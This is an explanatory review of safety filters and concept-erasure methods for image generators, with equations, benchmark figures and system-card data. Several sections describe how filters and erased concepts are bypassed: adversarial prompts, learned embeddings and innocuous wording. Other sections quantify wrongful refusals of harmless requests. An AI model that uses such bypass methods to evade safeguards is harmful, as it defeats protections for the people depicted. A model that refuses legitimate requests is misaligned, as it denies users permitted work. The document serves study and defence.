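# External safety filters and internal concept erasure in image generators: how each works, what it costs and how well it holds

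## How an image generator works and where a safety mechanism can be placed

A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 or Flux turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these systems on very large collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography, violence and copyrighted artwork. Stable Diffusion, whose files anyone can download, learned from more than 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs, and its developers chose not to exclude the pairs that carried a warning label. It can therefore produce such material too, and sometimes does so unasked. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave it prompts made of a country's name and the word "body". Nudity appeared in 35% of the images on average across 50 countries, and in over 75% for Japan.

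There are two broad ways to stop an image generator from producing unwanted pictures. One is to add a safety mechanism to a frozen model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay unchanged. The other is concept erasure, which changes the weights so that the model stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. Researchers disagree about which option reduces image quality more and which is harder for determined users to get around. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) claim in *Beyond the Safety Tax* that SafePatch, their separate network that corrects the picture as it forms, avoids the quality loss of weight editing. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how the generator turns a prompt into a picture.

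### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to an image in many small steps until nothing recognizable remains. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, write one such step as

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

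where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\beta_t$ sets how much noise the step adds. A neural network learns to predict the noise in the damaged image. Generation runs the other way: the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of what the network predicts, and repeats, typically around 50 times.

Doing this on full-size pictures is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed representation called the latent. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one (the encoder) shrinks an image and the other (the decoder) restores it. With a shrinking factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. The noise-predicting network then works only on latents, and its training minimizes

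$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the procedure added, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the numerical form of the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. In Stable Diffusion this network is a U-Net, which condenses the latent through a series of layers and then expands it again.

The caption reaches the U-Net by way of a text encoder. This is usually half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions, and it converts each word or word fragment (a token) into a vector. The link between those vectors and the picture is cross-attention:

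$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, one for each position in the latent. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors, one of each for every token, and $d$ is the length of a key. The model compares each query with all the keys, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one. Each position then receives the average of the values, using these weights. The token "face" should therefore get the largest weight at positions where a face is forming. Three learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values, and many erasure methods edit the key and value matrices, which act on the text.

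After the last denoising step, the decoder turns the clean latent into a picture in a single pass.

### Classifier-free guidance

Stable Diffusion strengthens the effect of the prompt with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the caption is sometimes missing, with an empty placeholder in its stead, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a text and without. At each step of generation the program asks for both predictions and combines them:

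$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c_p) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right)$$

- $z_t$ is the noisy latent at the current step.
- $c_p$ is the encoded prompt $p$.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the noise prediction without any text.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p)$ is the prediction given the prompt.
- $s_g$ is the guidance scale, a number that the user or developer chooses, usually no higher than 20.
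- $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the combined prediction that the program actually uses.

The difference in the brackets is how the prompt changes the prediction. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger scales amplify the change. For example, if the prediction at one position is 0.20 without text and 0.30 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

The same arithmetic can push an image away from a concept. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third prediction, conditioned on a list of unwanted terms such as "violence" and "nudity", and steers the image away from it. This is a form of inference-time guidance, which works during generation without training any weights.

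### Newer generators

Most experiments on safety mechanisms use U-Net versions of Stable Diffusion, but the leading image generators now have different designs. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux still remove noise, but they replace the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The transformer processes image patches and text tokens together and updates the text vectors at every layer, whereas the older design computes them once and keeps them fixed. Autoregressive generators such as Infinity break an image into discrete tokens and predict these in sequence, each from the prompt and the tokens already produced, instead of removing noise. A mechanism built around a U-Net's cross-attention or noise predictions will not necessarily work in either design, so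 good results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (from 2022) are weak evidence about current models.

### Following one request

The output for the prompt "japanese body" from the country experiment depends partly on how the generator was trained. Schramowski and colleagues searched the training collection for the 100 images closest to that phrase and found that 90% showed explicit nudity. Developers can filter out such images before training, as the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did. The skewed associations remained in that version, and were more frequent than in version 1.4 with SLD switched on. One possible reason is that the filtering did not extend to the text encoder, which had been trained separately beforehand.

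The next place for a safety mechanism is the prompt. A filter is a classifier outside the generator that accepts or refuses a prompt or a finished image without altering the image. A filter that looks for offensive words would find none in the prompt "japanese body". Software can also rewrite a prompt before the generator receives it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes both approaches. GuardT2I uses a language model to detect and reject adversarial prompts, and ORES uses one to replace restricted terms with safer alternatives.

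The prompt then passes through the text encoder, the cross-attention layers and the rest of the U-Net. A developer could have edited the weights in any of these three parts beforehand, and Xie and colleagues classify erasure methods by which part they edit. The choice matters in practice because an edited CLIP text encoder, for instance, can be reused in any other generator that relies on the same encoder.

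A safety mechanism can intervene during the denoising steps without changing the generator's weights. SLD-style guidance steers these steps using the generator's own predictions. A correction module, such as SafePatch, is a separately trained network that is attached to the frozen generator and adjusts its predictions.

The last place for a safety mechanism is after the image is finished. Stable Diffusion ships with a safety checker, an image filter that withholds pictures it classifies as inappropriate, but whoever runs the software can leave it out. Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts whose results the checker was known to block on lexica.art, a public website that had added image generation, and obtained the images without apparent restriction.

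### Sorting the mechanisms

Two questions separate these mechanisms: does the mechanism change the generator's weights, and does it refuse a picture or alter it?

| | Refuses the picture | Alters the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights unchanged** | Prompt filter, image filter | Prompt rewriting, inference-time guidance, correction module |
| **Weights changed** | No established method | Concept erasure, retraining on filtered data |

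One cell has no method because a model with edited weights still returns a picture for every prompt. Some methods come close to a refusal, though. Kim and Qi mention one that trains the model to produce structurally degraded images when a prompt names the erased concept. Users can see a wrongful refusal, but someone who receives an altered picture may never learn what the generator would otherwise have drawn.

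Much of the literature instead uses the words "internal" and "external", but inconsistently. Meng and colleagues call any method that intervenes in the generating process internal, which puts SLD in the same group as weight editing. Kumar and colleagues call SLD external because it leaves the weights alone and anyone with the model files can remove it. Kim and Qi also describe inference-time methods as operating externally, but classify them as concept erasure.

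The disagreement affects what a comparison appears to prove. Meng and colleagues attribute a loss of image quality to internal methods in general, but in their own measurements on harmless prompts, SLD scores worst at its strongest setting, and it changes no weights. They also list Stable Diffusion 2.1 as an external defense, although its safety comes from retraining on filtered data. Kumar and colleagues' classification is also inconsistent, because they mark Receler, which attaches small eraser modules to the cross-attention layers, as permanent in their table of methods but write that users can simply remove the modules.

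The clearest way to classify safety mechanisms is by whether they change the generator's own weights. From here on, "internal" means that a mechanism changes those weights, and "external" means that it leaves them frozen, however deeply it intervenes in the denoising. SLD and SafePatch are therefore both external. BLOCK, Kumar and colleagues' method, is internal because it replaces one of the model's layers. Persistence, meaning whether a mechanism stays in force when someone else holds and can modify the files, is a separate property and needs its own test.

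### Measuring safety

Most evidence for safety claims comes from standard prompts and automatic classifiers. The most common prompt set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released with SLD. It contains 4,703 prompts written by real users, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched lexica.art with 26 keywords and took the prompts of up to 250 top-ranked images for each. Only 1.5% of the prompts count as toxic by their wording, so the set is a good test of harm that the wording doesn't predict. But the search matched images rather than prompts, so any given prompt may produce nothing inappropriate even without a safety mechanism. A harmless result therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism worked.

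NudeNet is a classifier that detects exposed body parts. Its results depend on which detections each research team chooses to count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Meng and colleagues also counted breasts and buttocks, but only when the classifier's confidence reached 0.7.

For other kinds of harm, both teams added Q16, a classifier for a broad range of inappropriate content, and counted an image as unsafe if either classifier flagged it. Q16 tends to flag harmless images too. Schramowski and colleagues put its false-positive rate at roughly 9%, the overall rate of unsafe images measured for SLD at its strongest setting. When Meng and colleagues tested SafePatch against adversarial prompts (inputs chosen to obtain prohibited content despite a safety mechanism), the classifiers flagged 9% of the images as unsafe, but the researchers found none when they inspected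 the images themselves. Differences of a few percentage points between low rates are therefore not very reliable.

A safety mechanism's results should be compared with the baseline from the same experiment, because baselines differ between papers. For unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, Schramowski and colleagues reported 39% inappropriate images, while Meng and colleagues reported 27%.

### Measuring image quality

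To test whether a safety mechanism degrades harmless images, researchers usually generate images from the captions in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and compute up to three scores.

The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt, using the similarity of their CLIP vectors, and a higher score is better. It is misleading when the prompt names the concept the mechanism is supposed to remove, because removing the concept lowers the score. Kumar and colleagues leave out such prompts for this reason. Some papers instead report a CLIP distance, for which lower is better.

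FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole sets of images. An image-recognition network converts every image into a list of features, and the score is the distance between the two resulting distributions:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the features in each set, $\Sigma$ their covariance (how they vary together) and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, but FID does not reliably follow human judgment. SLD at full strength raised it from 14.43 to 18.76, yet about 64% of the participants in the developers' own user study rated the SLD images as good as the originals or better. The choice of comparison set matters as well. Meng and colleagues compare with real COCO photographs, which shows how realistic the output is, while Kumar and colleagues compare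 with the unmodified model's images and so measure how far the mechanism has changed them.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares images in pairs, again using the features of a neural network, and a lower value means that the two look more alike. Meng and colleagues use COCO photographs as the reference images, but a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many different pictures, so even a flawless generator would score badly. All the methods they compare score between 0.7465 and 0.7699, and SafePatch and the unprotected model both score 0.7562. Such close scores are poor evidence that a mechanism leaves harmless images unchanged. A more direct test would compare each image with the one that the unprotected model produces from the same prompt and starting noise.

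## Filtering prompts and finished images

A filter leaves the pictures it accepts unchanged, so its drawbacks come from its mistakes. It can let a harmful prompt or picture through or refuse a harmless one. In most filters, a classifier scores how closely the prompt or picture resembles prohibited material, and the filter refuses it if the score passes a threshold set by the developer. A stricter threshold catches more harmful material but also refuses more harmless material.

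### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The image filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 has public code but came with no documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it decides. CLIP's image encoder first turns the finished picture into a vector. The program compares this vector with 17 stored ones, each of which CLIP's text encoder produced from a word or phrase for an unwanted concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

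$$\cos(v, c_i) = \frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert c_i \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the picture's vector and $c_i$ the vector of concept $i$. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. The developers seem to have picked the 17 thresholds by hand. A comment in Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a version of the same code for another software library, describes them as "hand-engineered". The program also stores three "special care" vectors and lowers all 17 thresholds when a picture is close to one of them.

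The developers released the vectors without the words behind them, to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of candidates through CLIP and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concern sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts stand for children. The checker has no concepts for violence or gore, so it let through violent pictures, including some of children. Rando and colleagues argue that the lack of documentation kept app developers from learning that they needed another filter for such content.

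Meng and colleagues tested the checker on I2P, the set of real users' prompts in seven categories of harm. The table shows the share of images that their classifiers flagged as unsafe.

| Category | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% |
| Shocking | 37% | 31% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% |
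| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% |
| All categories | 27% | 21% |

The checker removed about two-thirds of the unsafe pictures in the sexual category and far fewer in the others. Some of the violent or shocking pictures may also have contained nudity, which would explain why the checker blocked any of them. A filter covers only the categories its developers built it for, so the overall removal rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the test.

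Even for nudity, the checker's effectiveness varied with the prompts. Meng and colleagues report that it removed 72.9% of the nudity in images generated from the "country body" prompts but only 53.5% for NSFW-200, a set of 200 explicit prompts written with ChatGPT. One weakness is that the checker summarizes the whole image in a single vector. Rando and colleagues found that an explicit detail in a crowded scene may change that vector too little to cross a threshold.

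The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker rejected 8 of 15. It rejected none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". Boykis (2022) had the same problem with a picture of dolphins. These errors happen because the checker inherits the associations CLIP learned from its training data.

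In Meng and colleagues' quality tests, adding the checker lowered the CLIP score on harmless COCO captions from 31.28 to 30.21, even though the checker does not alter the images it accepts. It may have wrongly blacked out some harmless images, which would then match their captions poorly.

Researchers have continued to build filters on CLIP. In *Espresso*, Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024) propose one such filter. They require concept removal to be effective, leave acceptable concepts alone and withstand adversarial prompts, and they claim that no earlier technique did all three.

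### What a prompt reveals and what a picture reveals

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. A trained text classifier can also consider the rest of the sentence, and the newest filters use a language model to check the request against a content policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes one such model, OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it on policy-labeling tasks and rewarded consistent judgments. The company can update its policies faster with this model than by retraining a classifier, but a reasoning model needs more computing power and time.

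A prompt filter can use information that the finished picture lacks. For example, GPT-4o's image generator refuses requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Nothing in the picture would show whether the artist named in the prompt is alive. Filtering the prompt also avoids spending computation on a picture that nobody will receive.

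However, a prompt filter checks the text before the image exists, so it can pass innocent wording such as "japanese body" that produces an unsafe image. Current systems have the same problem. According to the BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, the security firm Mindgard obtained gory and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT with a prompt that did not specify their subject.

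An image filter checks the finished image, whatever the prompt was, but it may lack context. OpenAI's policy for the GPT-4o generator allows hateful symbols in critical or educational settings, and the image alone won't always show whether it is meant for one. Edits of uploaded photographs are even harder to judge, because a filter that checks the instruction and the photograph separately may flag neither. For example, "Put her in a bikini" is an ordinary instruction for a cartoon character but an abusive one for a photograph of a classmate.

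### Setting the threshold

Developers describe a classifier's accuracy by its recall, the share of target items it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged items that are target items. Changing the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other.

OpenAI published accuracy figures for a classifier that checks whether an uploaded picture shows a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. The company tuned it to label borderline cases as children. The classifier recognized 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults, and about a fifth of the pictures it labeled as children showed something else. OpenAI accepts these false alarms because it considers missing a child worse than refusing to edit a picture of a young-looking adult.

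Most requests to a public service are harmless, and this makes even a small error rate costly. Suppose a service receives one million requests and 1% of them violate its policy. Its filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless requests:

- Of the 10,000 violating requests, the filter catches 9,500 and misses 500.
- Of the 990,000 harmless requests, it refuses 19,800.

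About two-thirds of all refusals are therefore mistakes, although both error rates look low. A stricter threshold might catch 99% of the violations but refuse 5% of the harmless requests. The filter would then miss 100 violations and wrongly refuse 49,500 requests.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose the service adds a second filter with the same error rates and refuses any request that either filter flags. The benefit depends on whether the two filters make the same mistakes.

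| | Violations missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 500 | 19,800 |
| Two filters, identical mistakes | 500 | 19,800 |
| Two filters, independent mistakes | 25 | 39,204 |
| Two filters, identical misses but independent wrongful refusals | 500 | 39,204 |

If the mistakes are independent, the second filter misses 5% of the 500 violations that the first one missed, which leaves 25. But it also refuses 2% of the harmless requests that the first one accepted. The last row shows the worst outcome, which is plausible because both filters might miss the same hard cases while refusing different harmless ones.

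The service could instead refuse only requests that both filters flag. If the filters made mistakes independently, wrongful refusals would fall to 396, but the service would miss 975 violations, almost twice as many as with one filter.

### OpenAI's hosted system

OpenAI runs ChatGPT's image generator on its own servers and can check every request at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes the sequence:

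1. Safety classifiers judge the request before it reaches the generator.
2. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to apply its content policies to both text and images, checks everything that goes into the generator, including uploaded pictures.
3. The same model checks the finished picture before the user receives it.

A violation at any of these points stops the request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model performs the first check in version 2.5, released in September. OpenAI also added a check that analyzes prompts and uploaded pictures together to detect malicious edits like the one in the bikini example.

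OpenAI tested version 2.0 with prompts designed to produce violating images. An automated grader judged each result ten times and used the consensus. OpenAI then counted how many of the violating images each layer of checks would have caught. It ran the test in standard mode and in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it generates an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
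|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected misses if mistakes were independent | about 20 | about 56 |

The last row is the product of the two layers' miss rates. The measured combined miss rates are only a little higher, so the two layers made largely different mistakes on these prompts. That is good evidence for using both, but their mistakes might not stay independent against someone who searches for prompts that defeat both at once.

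In thinking mode, the layers caught a smaller share of the violating pictures, but there were fewer to catch because OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The pictures that still broke the rules were probably harder to recognize. In each mode, less than 1% of all generated pictures broke the rules and got past both layers.

These figures come from OpenAI's test of its own product. The grader is also an AI model, and if it misses the same kinds of violations as the safety model, the test would count some violating pictures as harmless.

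The cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 also give no rate of wrongful refusals, so readers can't judge how much the extra safety inconveniences users. OpenAI published such rates for the GPT-4o generator in March 2025, comparing the prompt and output filters alone with a setup in which the chat model could also refuse requests.

| Test prompts | Setup | Unsafe output | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
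| From outside testers trying to defeat the safeguards | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe output but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. Both effects were much smaller on the real-world scenarios. A service that measures wrongful refusals only on ordinary requests could therefore overlook how often it refuses legitimate requests that come close to a prohibited subject.

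OpenAI compared two version 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, with version 2.0. Unsafe pictures got past the safeguards for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. Some categories also had few prompts. The percentages for sexual content would fit a set of 193 prompts, in which the apparent improvement from 2.07% to 0.52% would be a drop from four pictures to one.

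The filters mattered most for sexual content. Sunburst itself produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of those prompts, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. For hateful content, Sunburst itself produced a safe picture for 87.7% of the prompts.

OpenAI released version 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and added animated GIFs, as ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reported. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the release and its system card, OpenAI tested this version with 3,077 difficult prompts. The share of unsafe pictures that the safeguards failed to block was 1.72% for the new Sunburst and 2.14% for the new Flare. These rates are higher than those in the September card, but OpenAI found no significant overall difference between the new and old versions. The test probably changed, so rates from different cards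 don't show whether the system is getting safer.

Animation is a new problem for image filters because each frame of a GIF can be harmless while the movement or the order of the frames breaks the rules. OpenAI applies some stricter limits to GIFs than to still pictures but, according to Arab 48, admits that violations involving motion are still hard to detect.

According to the same report, OpenAI generates more than 4 billion images a week. At that rate, one wrongful refusal for every thousand images would mean about 4 million wrongful refusals a week.

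### When the rule is the problem

A classifier can only enforce the rules its operator has adopted, in the products where the operator applies it. For weeks, for example, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, uploaded photographs of real people, including children, and told it to undress them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* cites deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour.

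In January 2026, X introduced three restrictions:

- It blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.
- It limited image generation to paying subscribers.
- It blocked the creation of pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing, but only in countries where such pictures are illegal.

A better nudity classifier would not have been enough to enforce X's rules, because a detector for exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks can work perfectly and still accept a picture of someone in a bikini. The software must also establish whether the person is real, whether the user is editing a photograph or creating a new picture, and which country's law applies. The subscription requirement reduces the number of people who can make such images, but it does not screen the pictures, and a paying user may be just as abusive.

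A filter also has to cover every service that offers the generator. The Decoder describes changes on X, but xAI also offers Grok as a separate app. Unless the same restrictions apply there, someone whose request is refused on X can try again in the app. The security company Malwarebytes reports a test in which Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. Those numbers alone don't show whether a classifier failed or no rule prohibited the images.

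Uneven coverage can also lead to wrongful refusals. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the company's API rejected image requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT, even on the "low" moderation setting. This is only one person's account, but it is a reason to test a filter separately in every product that uses it.

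## Erasing a concept from the model's weights

Because anyone who runs the software can remove a filter, a developer who publishes a model's files may prefer to erase the unwanted concept from the weights. An erasure method edits a finished model, often within minutes or seconds. Retraining on filtered data has the same aim but takes far more computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the filtered training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the I2P prompts, that version still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

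### The steps of an erasure

Developers generally go through five steps:

1. Name the concept, usually with a word or phrase such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh".
2. Choose what the model should draw in its place.
3. Choose which other concepts should stay the same.
4. Edit the weights.
5. Check the edited model with prompts for the erased concept and for others.

An edit that targets a concept's name may not cover everything a developer wants to remove. For example, an edit aimed at "Van Gogh" might miss a prompt for "the painter of The Starry Night". The concept that replaces the erased one determines what users see afterwards. *SuMa* (2025) replaces "garbage truck" with the closely related semi-trailer truck, so that a street scene still contains a plausible vehicle. For the same erased object, *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) checks whether the model can still draw a tow truck. It also tests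 the model with paraphrases of the erased concept and adversarial prompts.

Methods also differ in the data they need. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate methods that need only text from those that also need pictures of the concept or its replacement. They found that more data brought most methods little benefit.

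### ESD: training against the model's own predictions

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. They wanted the edited model to make a picture less probable the more it resembles the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $c$ the concept, $\theta^*$ the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones. $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the picture shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Computing this probability seems to require a classifier, but Bayes' rule expresses it through the model's own distributions with and without the prompt. A diffusion model's noise predictions correspond to the gradients of these distributions. The result is a training target made entirely of noise predictions:

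$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

This is classifier-free guidance with a minus sign. If the original model predicts 0.20 without text and 0.30 for the concept, the target with $\eta = 1$ is 0.10. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model under edit produces a partly denoised image from the concept's name.
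2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in it twice, with the name and without any text.
3. The program combines these predictions into the target.
4. It adjusts the weights to bring the edited model's prediction for the concept closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such rounds with one image each. They needed no outside training pictures because the model generated its own. Ordinary guidance then strengthens the effect during generation. With a guidance scale of 7.5, and if the prediction without text hasn't changed, the combined prediction in the example falls from 0.95 before the edit to 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55.

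The choice of layers determines how far the erasure spreads. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and suits an artist's style that users request by name. ESD-u changes the other layers of the U-Net, which help to form an object or style even if the prompt doesn't mention it, so it is better suited to erasing nudity, which often appears without being requested. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

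The training target does not protect other concepts, as *CRCE* (2025) points out. Researchers soon recovered erased concepts with adversarial prompts, although the original paper had claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure even if they had the weights. Much of the later work tries to prevent such recovery.

### UCE: calculating the edit directly

Repeatedly training a model takes time and, as Kim and Qi note, can cause overfitting or damage the model's other abilities. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, which instead calculates new weights from a formula. UCE edits the key and value matrices in cross-attention, through which the prompt influences the image.

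Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices. For each concept $c_i$ in the set $E$ of concepts to edit, the developer picks a replacement $c_*$, and the desired output is $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_*$. An artist's name might receive the output for "art", and "nudity" the output for an empty prompt. The developer also lists a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. UCE finds the matrix $W$ that minimizes

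$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their new outputs. The second is the preservation term, which measures how far the listed harmless concepts have moved from their old ones. To write the solution compactly, let the columns of a matrix $X$ be the embeddings of all the listed concepts, edited and preserved, and the columns of $Y$ their desired outputs. For a preserved concept, the desired output is its old one. Setting the derivative to zero then gives the new weights in one step:

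$$W = YX^T\left(XX^T\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings point in enough different directions. *Empty SPACE* (2026) therefore describes UCE with a third term, which guarantees an inverse and also helps preserve other concepts. An earlier method, TIME, had only a general penalty on changes to the matrix, so developers could not choose which concepts to protect.

A small example shows what the preservation term can and can't do. Suppose each embedding is two numbers, and the original matrix returns the first. The developer wants to change one concept's output from 1 to 0 without changing the outputs for concepts A and B.

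| Concept | Embedding | Original output | Desired output | Result if A and B are on the list | Result if only B is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

With both A and B on the preservation list, the formula spreads the error, and every concept misses its desired output by a third. With only B on the list, the erasure is perfect, but A loses its original output because it overlaps with the erased concept. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leave more room for concepts that don't overlap, but long lists use up that room. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists, putting those of the thousand they hadn't erased on the preservation list. Image quality stayed close to the original up to about 100 erasures but had collapsed by 500.

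### Training against attempts to recover the concept

ESD and UCE edit the model's response to a name, but other inputs can still lead to the concept. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, address this with AdvUnlearn. It uses adversarial training, in which a program attacks the model during training so that the model learns to resist:

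$$\min_\theta\ \ell_u(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{\lVert c' - c_e\rVert_0 \le \epsilon} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c')$$

The condition on the right describes the attack, which starts from a prompt $c_e$ for the concept and changes at most $\epsilon$ tokens to find the version $c^*$ that best restores the erased content. The left side describes the defense, which uses ESD's training target to adjust the weights so that the concept is erased for $c^*$ too. Training alternates between the attack and the defense.

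Their first attempt damaged harmless images. It reduced the attack's success from 73.24% with plain ESD to 43.48%, but raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48. They then added a set of harmless prompts and a penalty for any difference between the edited and original models' predictions for these:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c} \sim C_{\text{retain}}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{c}) - \epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t \mid \tilde{c})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

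$C_{\text{retain}}$ is the set of harmless prompts, $\theta_o$ the original weights and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. The size of the quality loss that SafePatch claims to avoid depends partly on whether a weight edit includes such a penalty.

AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net, which gives a better balance between robustness and image quality and produces an encoder that other generators can reuse. But the unedited U-Net can still draw the concept if an attacker finds an input that triggers it. *BARRIER* (2026) reports that an attack that learns a new text embedding recovered nudity 66.31% of the time from AdvUnlearn, compared with 4.21% from STEREO.

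STEREO first searches for inputs that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the U-Net against them. Changing the U-Net reduces the generator's ability to draw the concept from any embedding, including one an attacker has learned. The effect on image quality is less clear. *SuMa* reports that STEREO's robustness lowers image quality, but in *BARRIER*'s nudity test STEREO scored slightly better than AdvUnlearn on FID and CLIP score. *SuMa* concentrates on narrow concepts such as garbage trucks, which may be harder to separate from similar concepts.

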